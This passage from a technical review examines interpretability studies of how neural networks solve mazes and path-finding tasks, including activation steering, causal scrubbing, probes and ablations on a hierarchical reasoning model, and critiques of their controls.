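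The student's explanation is that strongly negative activations in the fourth layer mark parts of the maze the agent has yet to visit. These activations rise toward zero as the agent collects the objects. In one channel, the average went from −12.6 to −0.8 over a game. Raising all the activations would therefore make the game look further advanced, at a point where the green key comes next. This doesn't explain the red key, which comes later still but needed a shift in the opposite direction.

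The explanation also raises the dispute about motivation and belief again. The offset changes the target without moving any object, so it looks more like a change of goal than the edit to channel 55 does. But if the offset works by making the network respond as though the blue key were already gone, it changes a belief about the state of the game.

The student also set the activations for three of the four arms to zero, and the agent then always went to the remaining arm. When the student shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the edited arms regardless of which objects they held, so the edit acts on places rather than particular objects. The edit may have lowered the value the network assigns to those places, or it may have kept the network from detecting what was there. Editing only the corridor in front of an object, and not the area around the object, might distinguish between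 these explanations.

### Edits outside the normal range

In another Heist experiment, the student could redirect the agent to different objects by setting one channel at a single location to different values. Most of the values that worked were beyond the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activations. The student therefore treated these edits as a way to explore what the weights can do, and relied more on the edits that set activations to zero, which is within the normal range.

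The same caution applies to the mouse. Channel 55 normally has a value of about 0.6 at the cheese, so an edit of +5.5 is roughly nine times the usual signal. The later layers never received a value that large in training, and they may respond to it very differently from how they respond to cheese. Mini and colleagues also chose the strength by trying several values on one maze.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of three common editing methods and found that all of them moved activations away from the values a network produces by itself. Some of these departures are harmless, because later layers ignore them. Others activate hidden pathways that the network doesn't normally use, and the edit can then produce exactly the behaviour the experimenter predicted.

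Using only natural values doesn't fully avoid the problem. Suppose a network's activations are pairs of numbers that always lie within a circle of radius r around zero. (r, 0) and (0, r) are both possible, but taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the circle at a distance of r√2 from zero. Resampling the mouse's channels similarly combines 11 channels from one maze with 117 from another that has different walls.

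Measuring how far an edit departs from normal activations is therefore useful, but it cannot show whether the edit worked for the right reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that this cannot be checked against known answers in a real network, because nobody knows in advance which edits use the network's own mechanism. For the mouse, resampling is better evidence of the channels' normal role than the more striking single-activation edit, because it at least gives each replaced channel values it could really have had. Repeating the single edit at strengths from 0.6 upward would be a simple additional check. If the mouse began to respond only far above the normal range, the edit would be weak evidence of how it ordinarily finds cheese.

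### What steering leaves open about route-finding

These experiments support the claim that the mouse's network represents where the cheese is and uses this to choose its moves, but they do not show that it computes a route. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of a network that plays Sokoban, likewise criticises several maze studies, including that of Mini and colleagues, for identifying what a network represents without analysing the algorithm it has learned. The study changed the Sokoban network's weights so that activations representing a plan travelled farther without fading, and the network then solved the level. Unlike the mouse edits, which change only the mouse's destination, this edit changes how the plan develops.

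Steering can also succeed without planning, as it seems to have done with the Craftax agent described earlier. *Searching for Goals*, another write-up of that experiment, concludes that the agent has no long-range reasoning that could be redirected to a new goal. The mouse could be similar, since the straight-line rule also responds when the target changes.

The retargeting scores average over every open square, without separating the targets for which the straight-line rule takes a wrong turn. If the mouse did about as well on those targets as on other squares equally far from its usual route, that rule would be a poor explanation of its success.

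The more direct test described in the previous section, changing distant openings, doesn't require editing activations. Moving the real cheese is the better way to set the target in such a test, because it redirects the mouse better than any of the edits and keeps the network's activations natural.

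## Identifying the algorithm inside path-finding transformers

The edits to the mouse's network showed what guides its movement, but not how it turns a target into a route. Researchers have learned more about how routes are found by studying small transformers that read a list of connections and write out a path. Some of these networks have only one attention head per layer. An attention head lets one position in the text fetch information from other positions. Because each fetch has a source and a destination, an experimenter can trace which information moved between which positions, then test whether the answer depended on it.

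### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer to find paths in 16-node binary trees, where every node except the root has exactly one parent and no node has more than two children. The input listed the tree's connections, then the goal (always a leaf, meaning a node without children), then the root. The output was the path from root to goal. After training on 150,000 trees, the network got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

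The path may fork at every step down from the root, but it never forks on the way up from the goal. The network makes use of this by working upward internally, although it has to write the path downward. The star graph used earlier shows how. Its arms are 7 → 3 → 9 → 4 and 7 → 5 → 1 → 8, and the goal is 8:

1. In the first layer, the head copies the first node of each connection into the position of the second. The position of 8 in the pair "1 8" now also holds 1. The head also copies the goal, 8, into the last position in the text, where the network will choose its next node.
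2. In the second layer, the head looks for the connection that ends in 8, finds 1 stored there, and copies it to the last position.
3. In the third layer, the head looks for the connection that ends in 1 and fetches 5. Since 5 is a child of the current node, 7, the network writes 5.

Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining. Each layer after the first climbs one level, so this six-layer network can climb five. Probes supported the first step. After the first layer, a probe could read both ends of a connection from the second node's position with an F1 score of 1.00, the maximum, compared with 0.11 before that layer.

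To test the climbing, they used a form of resampling called causal scrubbing. Their hypothesis was that the head in layer ℓ passes on the node ℓ − 1 steps above the goal and nothing else that matters. If so, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that place, however much they differ elsewhere. They swapped in each head's output from such a tree and measured how much of the network's performance survived:

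share recovered = (L_random − L_edited) / (L_random − L_original)

Here L is the loss, a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, and L_random is the loss of a solver that assigns every symbol the same probability. The network recovered close to 100% for goals up to five steps away.

This test is more demanding than showing that an edit changes the output, because it predicts that a large change to the input will make no difference. But a head that did nothing would also pass. To rule that out, one could swap in the output from a tree with a different node in that place, which should make the answer wrong. It seems unlikely that the heads are inactive, since the attention patterns show that they attend to the expected nodes, but those patterns come from selected examples.

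### Beyond the network's depth

A 16-node tree can have paths much longer than five steps, and the network solved most of those too. On long paths, the scrubbing test still worked for the first four layers. But when Brinkmann and colleagues swapped the outputs of the last two heads, the network gave wrong answers with high confidence, so those heads must do something other than climb the tree.

Part of the explanation is that the network climbs from several places at once. Some positions in the text, such as commas, contain no information needed for the task, and the network uses them as working memory. In each of these "register" positions, it selects a node and climbs from there. If the last position holds the stretch B → C → goal and a register holds A → E → B, joining them at B gives a longer path without further climbing.

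To check that the network uses these stretches, the researchers replaced the registers' activations after the fourth layer with those from another tree. The swap made no difference for goals up to four steps away, very little at five, and a large difference beyond that. The short paths are a good negative control, since the swap should matter only where the climb from the goal falls short.

The network sets the registers' starting nodes before the goal appears in the input. For example, one register nearly always starts from node 6, unless node 6 is a leaf or has not yet appeared. Since the starting nodes cannot depend on the goal, this looks more like preparing several stretches of path in case one helps than planning a useful halfway point.

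The last two layers also apply a local heuristic, raising the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own and lowering those of leaves. The heuristic doesn't use the goal's location, but it works well on long paths because few nodes lie off them. A 13-step path uses 14 of the 16 nodes, so a child off the path is nearly always a leaf. Brinkmann and colleagues still recovered most of the network's performance on paths of all lengths when they scrubbed everything except the contributions of this heuristic and the registers.

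The network therefore searches on short paths and relies partly on a heuristic on long ones. We can't tell from the overall accuracy of 99.7% how much each contributes. Running the leaf rule alone on the test trees, separately for each path length, would provide a baseline for the heuristic's accuracy without search.

Although the network trained on connections in shuffled order, Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only lists that start at the leaves and work up to the root. Each position in this kind of transformer can draw only on earlier text, so the order of the list affects which stretches of path a register can assemble. They report that other orders seem to involve similar mechanisms with different registers, but describe this observation as preliminary.

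The depth limit applies only when the network has to find the next node without writing anything first. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn the same kind of task if it first writes the path from the goal up to the root and then writes it again in reverse. One head finds the next node, and a second tracks whether the network is on the way up or down. Because the network climbs one node per written step instead of one per layer, a single layer is enough for trees of any depth.

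Both results depend on every node having a single parent. Backward chaining still counts as path search, because a distant connection can change which exit is right. But a list of maze connections doesn't show which cell is nearer the start, so a cell may have several neighbours that could be its parent.

### Merging sets of reachable nodes

The six-layer network in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* faced graphs whose paths can merge as well as split. It handled goals 20 steps away, far beyond the five levels that six layers could cover one at a time. The paper attributes this to path merging, the algorithm described earlier, in which each layer joins the nodes' sets of reachable nodes.

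Suppose eight nodes form a chain, 1 → 2 → … → 8, and the first layer records each node's own connection. Each later layer expands every node's set by adding the set of the farthest node already in it.

| Node | After reading connections | First merge | Second merge | Third merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–5 | 1–8 |
| 2 | 2–3 | 2–4 | 2–6 | 2–8 |
| 3 | 3–4 | 3–5 | 3–7 | 3–8 |
| 5 | 5–6 | 5–7 | 5–8 | 5–8 |

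Node 1's reach grows from one step to two to four, and would grow to eight if the chain were longer. Three merges are enough to show that node 2 leads to node 8, whereas backward chaining from node 8 would need six lookups to arrive at node 2. If the start had a second exit into another chain, the network could choose the exit whose set of reachable nodes contains the goal.

The network could also run the algorithm in the other direction, with each node storing the nodes from which it can be reached.

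### Tracing the merges in a trained network

Brinkmann and colleagues started with a hypothesis about each head. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* instead reconstructs the computation for one example at a time, then checks whether it fits an algorithm. It examines attention operations, each of which moves information from one position to another in a given layer.

The method first looks for the operations that matter. In the last layer, it sets each attention weight at the final position to zero and checks whether the score of the network's answer drops by more than 0.4. It also raises each weight to the largest value in its row. This second test is necessary because some heads attend to every position except one, so the exception carries the information. The method then changes the weights in earlier layers in the same two ways to find those that affect either the answer or an important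 operation in the last layer.

Next, the method tries to explain each important operation. It replaces one node name at a time with a name that isn't in the graph, or erases the code for one position in the text, while holding the earlier attention fixed. If this changes how strongly the operation's two positions match, the operation must depend on that name or position code. For example, if a position holding nodes 1, 2 and 3 copies information from one holding 3, 4 and 5, and only a change to node 3 disrupts the match, then the network has joined the two sets at the node they share.

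Finally, the method works up from the input. It accepts an operation only if earlier accepted operations could have supplied the information it depends on, and it discards any that don't lead to the answer. An example counts as explained by path merging if an unbroken series of merges carries every node on the correct path to the final position.

The paper applied this method to 100 examples at each lookahead (the number of steps a solver must examine to know the right exit). In the network trained on balanced graphs, which were designed to prevent shortcuts, path merging explained 92% to 99% of examples at every lookahead from 1 to 19. The method does not find path merging in every network, since in an untrained network with random weights it found path merging in only 5% of examples at a lookahead of 1 and in none at longer lookaheads.

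### Path merging behind wrong answers

But random weights are an easy control to pass. A network that has learned something but still gets the answers wrong is a better control, and *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* includes two such networks. In each cell below, the first number is the share of correct answers and the second is the share of examples in which the method found path merging.

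| Network trained on | Lookahead 5 | Lookahead 12 | Lookahead 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced graphs, lookahead up to 20 | 100% / 98% | 99% / 97% | 98% / 92% |
| Balanced graphs, lookahead up to 12 | 100% / 98% | 100% / 99% | 50% / 84% |
| Naive random graphs | 26% / 88% | 40% / 59% | 52% / 67% |

At a lookahead of 5, the network trained on naive graphs was right 26% of the time, about what it would get by guessing among the exits from the start. Yet the method explained 88% of the examples. If the two figures come from comparable examples, the method explained the network's computation but the network answered wrongly in at least 62% of them. The network trained on lookaheads up to 12 was at chance at a lookahead of 19, where the graphs have room for only two branches of that length, but the method still found path merging in 84% of examples.

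So "explained" means only that a series of merges brought information about the nodes on the correct path to the final position. The network might still answer wrongly, for instance because it also brought in the nodes of a wrong branch and could not tell which exit leads to the goal. Reporting the explained share separately for right and wrong answers would show whether finding the algorithm predicts success.

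This doesn't undo the result for the balanced network. The network answers almost perfectly at lookaheads that climbing one level per layer could not cover, on graphs designed to defeat simpler rules, and path merging would account for that. But the case for path merging depends more on this behaviour than the 92% to 99% figures suggest. The method also excludes operations that fit neither path merging nor copying from nodes reachable from the start or goal, and the paper acknowledges that the network may also use other algorithms or heuristics on some examples. A test closer to Brinkmann and colleagues' would replace one node's stored set with a set that contains the goal and check whether the network then goes toward that node.

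The same analysis can test whether inefficient merging explains the limited range of the network trained on lookaheads up to 12. A merge is inefficient when it does not use the largest sets available. In the second merge above, for example, node 1 could fetch from node 2 instead of node 3 and would then reach only node 4. At a lookahead of 19, the network that failed used the largest sets in 78% of its merges, and the one that succeeded did so in 86%. This difference may contribute to the failure, but because both networks often merge inefficiently, it does not look large enough to establish that inefficient merging is the explanation.

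### Choosing connections by distance

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) give a third account, which involves neither climbing nor merging. They trained two-layer transformers to write shortest paths in graphs of three to ten nodes. The connections had no direction and could form loops, so these graphs are closer than the trees to a maze with loops. The trained network scored 99.42% on graphs it had not seen before, while one-layer networks could not learn the task.

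After the first layer, the marker that follows each connection in the text holds an embedding, a list of numbers standing for that connection. Cohen and colleagues compared the distances between these embeddings with distances from spectral graph theory. One first builds the line graph, in which every connection becomes a node, and two of these nodes are joined if the connections share an endpoint. From this one computes

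L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

where A records which connections are joined, D how many neighbours each has, and I is the identity matrix. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues give each connection a set of coordinates, and connections that are close in the graph tend to get similar ones. The two sets of distances agreed well. Their cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.93 in the network with one head per layer and 0.83 in the one with eight.

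In the second layer, some heads attend to the connections at the current node and others to those at the goal. Cohen and colleagues turned these observations into an algorithm called Spectral Line Navigation. At each step, it follows whichever of the current node's connections has the smallest spectral distance to any connection at the goal. The algorithm found the shortest path in 99.32% of cases.

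The closeness of 99.32% and 99.42% is much weaker evidence than it looks, because two methods that are both nearly always right must nearly always agree. Their errors are more informative. Knutson and colleagues' comparison of a recurrent network with dead-end filling was convincing because the two made the same mistakes on mazes with loops. The algorithm's score also seems inflated. One eigenvector was enough for about 80% of the graphs, but for the others Cohen and colleagues used as many as it took to find the shortest path, whereas a real solver would have to choose the number without knowing the answer.

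In this design, the embedding of a connection can't reflect connections that come later in the text, so Cohen and colleagues shuffled and relabelled each graph 100 times and averaged the distances between embeddings. The averages resemble spectral distances, but the network has to find the path from a single ordering.

Their best test was to predict how large the network must be. If it must represent relations among all the connections in a graph, it should need at least as many dimensions (numbers per position) as there are connections, and a ten-node graph can have 45. Networks with 64 dimensions learned the task and one with 32 did not. The smaller network did learn when they limited the graphs to 15 or 25 connections, but it failed at 35. These results fit the spectral account, but a small network might fail on denser graphs whatever method it uses. It is also hard to see why the network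 would need 45 dimensions when the best match used only four eigenvectors in every network except the one with eight heads.

Whether this counts as search depends partly on the definition. The rule is greedy and never compares two routes, so it fails the strict definition. It resembles the straight-line rule, but its distance accounts for walls. In the perfect version of the nine-cell maze, b1 is right beside the goal on the page but seven steps away through the openings, so a distance that follows the openings would not lead the solver into b1. Because the coordinates are computed from the whole graph, closing a distant connection can change which exit looks nearest. If the answer changes correctly when such a connection is closed, the method is path search as defined here, even though most of the computation goes into the distances rather than into exploring routes.

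The evidence that the network works this way is still mostly correlational. Cohen and colleagues found no sign of the traditional algorithms, but a two-layer network could still be chaining connections. Ye and colleagues put the limit for two layers at nine steps, and no shortest path in a ten-node graph is longer than that. One could test the spectral account by moving one connection's embedding closer to the embeddings of connections at the goal, leaving the rest of the graph unchanged, and checking whether the network now chooses that connection.

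### The map inside maze transformers

*Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* announced the project that began work on maze transformers, with the similar aim of learning how models search internally. So far, the project has revealed much more about how these networks store the maze than about how they find a way through it.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues used linear probes to reconstruct a maze from the network's activations. *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* reports that this internal map forms during training at about the time the network suddenly gets better at new mazes. Slides by Spies describe a control network that only had to follow corridors without forks. It did not form such a map, which is evidence that the map is more than a by-product of reading a list of connections. Researchers tried to change the original network's route by editing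 along the directions the probes had found, but the edits failed.

Spies and colleagues nicknamed their two transformers Stan and Terry. Stan solved 96.6% of its test mazes and Terry solved 94.3%. Both have about 19 million parameters, and they differ mainly in how they track positions in the text. Stan learned a separate embedding for each position, while Terry uses rotary embeddings, which make it easier to handle texts longer than those in training.

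In the text format, a semicolon follows each connection. In the first layer, three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's attend from the semicolon to the two cells just before it and copy them to the semicolon's position. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, one of Stan's three heads mostly copies cells of one colour and the other two mostly copy cells of the other colour. Neighbouring cells always have different colours, so together the three heads copy both ends of each connection.

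Spies and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the activations after the first layer to split them into features, then trained decision trees to find which features showed that a given connection was present. Terry had one feature per connection, while Stan had two, one shared by all connections and one specific to that connection. This may be why the earlier edits failed in networks with learned position codes, since pushing the activations along the single direction a probe finds would also disturb the shared feature.

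They then compared the features with the heads. In Stan, the heads' output at the semicolon closely resembled the features once they adjusted for the shared feature. They chose the size of that adjustment to maximise the resemblance, so a second check is more persuasive. They replaced one head's output with its average from mazes without the connection and measured how far the connection's feature fell. Each feature depended on the heads that fetch its cells, with the same chessboard pattern. In Terry, the heads also affected the features, but without a clear division of labour. Two independent methods therefore agree on where Stan's map comes from and, somewhat less clearly, on where Terry's comes from.

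### Adding and removing connections

To test whether the networks use these features, Spies and colleagues edited them in 200 mazes for each connection. To add a connection, they set its feature to its highest observed value at every semicolon. To remove one, they set the feature to zero. An edit succeeded if the network then behaved as if the connection had actually been added to or removed from the maze.

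In Stan, adding a connection worked in 35% of cases, but removing one never worked. In Terry, both edits worked, though additions were again more effective. This is good causal evidence for the map, because a damaged network would be unlikely to produce the exact route that fits a maze it was never shown.

Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks may rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. Stan's score of zero on the removal test can be explained more simply by the length of the texts. The test mazes had more connections than Stan had seen in training, and it could not solve texts that long even before the edit. Its score therefore doesn't show how it responds to removal, and only Terry's results can be evidence for an asymmetry.

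Even in Terry, adding a connection is a much larger edit than removing one. A connection normally appears at one semicolon. Adding it means switching on its feature at every semicolon, and a 5×5 perfect maze has 24. Removing it changes only one position in practice, because the feature is already zero almost everywhere else. Adding a connection may therefore affect the network's output more than removing one.

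A removed connection may also leave traces, because the names of its two cells are still in the text and later layers could look them up again without using the semicolon. An added connection has no such text working against it. To separate these explanations, one could add a connection at a single semicolon, or block later layers from reading the two cells after removing a connection. If additions still worked better, that would be stronger evidence that the networks respond more to the presence of a connection than to its absence.

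The size of the edit also matters. Setting features to a fixed value of 10 usually worked less well than setting them to the highest observed value. As with the mouse's channel 55, a large value can be outside the range the later layers learned to handle.

Stan's 35% is informative because Stan failed when Spies and colleagues gave it too many connections in the text, but sometimes found the right route when they switched on an extra connection inside the network. Its difficulty with longer texts therefore seems to come at least partly from reading them, since its learned codes don't carry over to positions beyond those it trained on.

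A model that gives wrong answers may still have a map. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested several language models on small mazes. When prompted to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of 5×5 mazes given as lists of connections, but only 34% when they were drawn as grids of characters. Li and colleagues conclude that such models do not develop robust spatial world models. The drop shows that performance depends on the format, but as with the Claude models and the maze pictures, the trouble may lie in reading the maze. The mazes also had loops, and the team accepted only one path for each, so some answers marked wrong may have been correct.

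### From a map to a route

A network that searches for paths must have access to the maze's connections and use them. If every attempt to edit the network's map of them failed, that would count against search, while a successful edit removes that objection. But showing that a network uses a map doesn't identify its method, because backward chaining, path merging, spectral distances and wall-following all need the connections too.

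Even a rule that looks no further than the next cell's exits can pass the editing test. The rule from the nine-cell maze, which avoids a neighbour without another exit, can be extended so that it otherwise steps to the neighbour nearest the goal in a straight line. If an experimenter switches on the missing connection between b2 and c2 in the perfect version of that maze, b2 is no longer a dead end. It is also nearer the goal than a3, so at a2 the solver now steps to b2 and follows the new shortest route, a1, a2, b2, c2, c1.

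An experimenter could use the features that Spies and colleagues found to run a version of the mouse's distant-opening test inside the network. The experimenter would change only the feature for a connection many steps beyond a fork, then check whether the move at the fork changes. The reported success rates combine near and distant changes, so they don't show whether a distant change alone affects that move.

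The features also come from the first of six layers, so the five later layers, where the networks must do most of the route-finding, remain largely unexplained. Researchers could search those layers for the traces that the other studies found. If Terry chains backward, some activation at the position where it chooses a move should represent the cell one step from the goal, then in the next layer the cell two steps away. If it merges sets, the activations for a cell should carry information about increasingly distant cells in later layers. Researchers could then swap activations between mazes that agree on the relevant cell or set but differ elsewhere, as Brinkmann and colleagues did with trees, and check that the route stays the same. Swapping activations between mazes that disagree on that cell or set should change the route in a way that follows from the algorithm.

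## Checking probes and ablations against random ones: the hierarchical reasoning model

The hierarchical reasoning model, a widely discussed recurrent network from 2025, is harder to trace than the path-finding transformers because it reuses eight layers until it has run the equivalent of 384. Studies of it have mostly used broader methods, such as erasing a whole state or removing one direction from it. Several of their results look much less informative when compared with the results of a random edit or a constant answer.

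### A fast state and a slow state

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, introduced a network of 27 million parameters with two blocks of four transformer layers. Each block keeps its own state, which consists of 512 numbers for every square of the maze. The blocks update their states in turn:

fast ← F(fast, slow + maze)

slow ← S(slow, fast)

In each cycle, the fast block updates twice and the slow block once. Two cycles form a round, and the network runs up to 16 rounds. It produces its answer from the slow block's state alone.

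Wang and colleagues say the slow block handles "abstract planning" and the fast one handles detailed computation. When they decoded the network's intermediate answers on a maze, it appeared to explore several paths at once, eliminate blocked or inefficient ones, and then refine what was left. They acknowledge that this does not establish which algorithm the network uses.

The network was trained on only 1,000 mazes from Maze-Hard, the set of 30×30 mazes described earlier. The paper calls its path-finding nearly perfect, but Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, reports a score of 74.5%. Much of the gap comes from scoring, since only one of many shortest paths counts as correct in Maze-Hard. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, ran the released network and accepted any unbroken path that avoided walls and did not branch. Under this scoring, the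 network succeeded on 92% to 94% of test mazes.

The simplest straight-line rule, always moving closer to the goal, cannot explain this. Without walls, opposite corners of a 30×30 grid are 58 steps apart, and Wang and colleagues kept only mazes whose shortest path is longer than 110 steps. Every solution therefore includes at least 26 steps away from the goal, so the rule would fail on every maze.

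An eight-layer transformer of the same size, making a single pass, solved none of the mazes. But the comparison changes several things at once, including the repetition, the two states and the training method, so it can't show that the two levels caused the difference.

### What the two levels add

Other researchers separated these factors, mostly on other puzzles. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports tests on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) replaced the two blocks with one larger block. Jolicoeur-Martineau worked with the tiny recursive model, a simplified descendant that also keeps two states, as did Glass and colleagues.

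| Study | Puzzles | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | ARC-AGI-1 | Ordinary transformer inside the same outer loop | Within about 5 points |
| Ge and colleagues | Not stated; their other tests used Sudoku | One eight-layer block, one state | Similar or slightly better |
| Rodrigues and Kang | Sudoku | Recurrent transformer with one state | Slightly better |
| Jolicoeur-Martineau | Sudoku | One block shared by both states | 87.4%, up from 82.4% |
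| Jolicoeur-Martineau | Sudoku | One state instead of two | 71.9%, down from 87.4% |
| Glass and colleagues | Mazes, among others | One state with fast and slow parts | 94.2% on mazes, against 94.5% |

Repetition mattered far more than hierarchy. On ARC-AGI-1, going from one round to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Much of the benefit came from training. A network trained with up to 16 rounds but stopped after one scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one round. In the Sudoku comparison by Rodrigues and Kang, the best recurrent transformer solved 51.4% of puzzles and the one-pass transformer at most 0.4%. (The 51.4% is the best of several checkpoints, or saved stages of training, chosen on the test puzzles themselves. A later checkpoint solved only 25.4%.)

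The drop to 71.9% with a single state seems to contradict the other results. Jolicoeur-Martineau explains the drop without assuming a hierarchy. In this explanation, the slow state holds the current answer and the fast state is working memory, so a network with one state has to store both in the same place.

Only Glass and colleagues tested the question on mazes. Their network has a single state made of running averages, some changing quickly and others slowly, and it produces its answer from the slow half. Two training runs reached 95.1% and 93.3% accuracy, about the same as the two-state model. Separate states are therefore unnecessary for mazes, at least in the tiny model, but different speeds might still matter. On Sudoku, giving all parts of the state the same speed cut accuracy from 91.2% to 81.9%, but the paper does not repeat that test on mazes. None of these studies replaced the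 original model's two blocks with an ordinary transformer and retrained it on mazes.

### How quickly the path appears

Rodrigues and Kang decoded the original network's answer after every round. The answer was a valid path for 24.7% of mazes after the first round and 88.7% after the second, and the share then levelled off near 93%. On Sudoku, accuracy kept improving over many rounds.

The network solves the mazes too quickly to be using a plain breadth-first search in which information spreads one square per layer. Two rounds amount to 48 layers, so searches spreading from the start and the goal would cover at most 96 steps between them, too few to meet on a path of more than 110 steps. The network could still be searching, because attention lets a layer draw on distant squares. It might merge longer and longer stretches of path, as the balanced-graph transformer seemed to do, or it might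 mark likely-looking corridors first and repair the breaks in the next round. The percentages alone are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

### Erasing a state and swapping it

To see what each state contributes, Rodrigues and Kang set one of them to zero in every round and ran the network on 200 mazes. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| State set to zero | Squares labelled correctly | Path squares labelled correctly | Valid paths |
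|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | −0.8 | −2.7 | −32.5 |
| Fast | −0.4 | −1.4 | −8.5 |

The damage barely shows in the first column, as with step accuracy earlier, because for most of a maze's 900 squares the network only has to copy the input. A loss of 0.8 points is about seven squares per maze.

Zeroing the slow state only in the last round lowered the share of mazes with valid paths by 38.5 points, to 55%. The zeroing must have come before that round's updates, because the network reads its answer from the slow state, which would otherwise have been all zeros. So the network rebuilt a valid path in one round more than twice as often as it finds one in its first round. The fast state, which was not zeroed, probably accounts for the difference.

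The swapping experiment supports the same conclusion. Rodrigues and Kang replaced one state with the corresponding state from a different maze, using 250 pairs of mazes. From the fifth round onward, swapping in another maze's fast state lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, from a baseline of 92%. Swapping in another maze's slow state had little effect until the last round, when it lowered the share by 26 points. They conclude that the fast state carries the path while the network is working and that the slow state matters most at the output. This does not fit well with the description of the slow state as the planner.

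Swapping the fast state does much more harm than zeroing it in any single round, which never lowered performance by more than 4.5 points. After zeroing, the network can recover what it lost from the maze and the slow state, whereas swapping gives it wrong information that conflicts with both. The recurrent network of Bansal and colleagues recovered from a similar swap and solved the original maze, but the hierarchical reasoning model often did not, even with 11 rounds left and its own slow state intact.

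The contents of the swapped state are less certain. A fast state from another maze contains information about that maze's walls as well as its path, and either could cause the damage. The reported figures also count only broken paths, so they don't show whether the new answers resembled the other maze's path. A good control would use two mazes with the same solution but different walls elsewhere. If the fast state matters because it carries the path, swapping it between them should do little harm.

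### Probes that barely beat a constant answer

Rodrigues and Kang also trained linear probes to predict properties of the network's answer from its states. After the last round, probes predicted whether the marked path was valid with 95.7% accuracy from the slow state and 92.1% from the fast state. They report that probe accuracy for such properties rises over the rounds, reaching about 90%.

But the answers also improve over the rounds, which changes how well one can do without looking at the network. The first row below follows from the shares of valid paths given earlier.

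| Predicting whether the path is valid | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commoner answer | About 75% | About 93% |
| Probe on the slow state | 84.6% | 95.7% |
| Probe on the fast state | 68.3% | 92.1% |

The fast-state probe does no better than the constant answer in either round. The slow-state probe beats it in both, but its advantage shrinks from about nine points to about three. The high accuracy at the end therefore mostly reflects how often the network succeeds.

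Probes for single squares are more convincing. They classified squares as on or off the shortest path with almost 99% accuracy from either state, while always answering "no" would score at most 88%. The high accuracy is unsurprising for the slow state, because the network's output layer is a linear readout of it. A probe for each square's distance from the start would have been more useful for recognising breadth-first search. Rodrigues and Kang tried one but marked the result as unreliable.

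### Removing a probe's direction

A probe finds a direction in the state along which the property varies. To test whether the network uses that direction, Rodrigues and Kang removed it:

z ← z − (z · w)w

Here z is the state and w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. After the removal, z has no component along w, and the part of z at right angles to w is unchanged. As a negative control, random directions were removed in the same way. On both mazes and Sudoku, removing the probe directions had small effects, comparable to those of removing random ones.

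Without the control, even a small drop in accuracy might have looked like evidence that the network relies on the property. The control is also a weak test, because a random direction accounts on average for only 1/512 of the squared length of a 512-number state, so removing it should do almost nothing. Even so, removing the probe directions didn't have a clearly larger effect than removing random ones.

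This result shows that we can't infer that the network uses a property just because a probe can read it, but it doesn't show that the network ignores the property. The same information may be present along other directions, or the network may restore it from the maze, which it receives again at every fast update. One could check by training a new probe after the removal. If it works as well as the old one, the edit didn't remove the information.

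There is good reason to expect that for some properties. Rodrigues and Kang trained each probe five times on different samples and compared the directions. For walls and for squares on the shortest path, the slow-state directions were similar each time, with average cosines of 0.79 and 0.77, where 1 means identical. The averages for dead ends and junctions were 0.02 and 0.07, close to what random directions give. If several unrelated directions all predict dead ends, removing one of them is unlikely to remove the network's information about dead ends.

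Some of the properties are also unlikely to affect how a solver finds a path. For example, a solver can find a path without representing whether the finished path is valid. Removing that information might affect when the solver stops without changing the path.

*H-Probes* (2026) applied the same test to language models solving arithmetic word problems, after training probes for the depth of items in a hierarchy and the distance between them. Removing the directions for distance hurt two 14-billion-parameter models more than removing the same number of random directions. So the method doesn't guarantee the failure seen in the maze network, although removing several directions at once is a stronger edit than removing one.

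### Top features against random features

A sparse autoencoder might find better units than a probe. Rodrigues and Kang trained autoencoders with 2,048 features on the network's states, set the 50 most strongly active features to zero, and compared the damage with that from zeroing 50 random features. On 300 mazes, valid paths fell by 2.99 points with the top features and 3.35 with the random ones, a difference that could easily be chance. On Sudoku, the top features did more damage than random ones in sets of 16 (3.08 points against 2.13), but not in larger sets.

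They conclude that the network's computation is distributed over its state instead of depending on a few important features. They also checked whether the model's training method was responsible, since it adjusts the weights using only the last update of each state. To do this, they trained two new networks on Sudoku, one with this method and one using all the updates in a round. Removing the top 50 features lowered the first network's score by 1.59 points and the second's by 29.64. Removing 50 random features lowered the scores by 1.37 and 29.63 points.

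The near-perfect match in the second network could also come from errors in converting the state to features and back. To remove a feature, the experimenter converts the state into features, sets some to zero and converts the rest back. The conversion is never exact, so it can lower performance even when no feature is removed. Rodrigues and Kang measured the drop from the untouched network, so their figures include this error. If the conversion alone lowered the second network's score by about 29 points, the top and random sets would look equally important whatever they contained.

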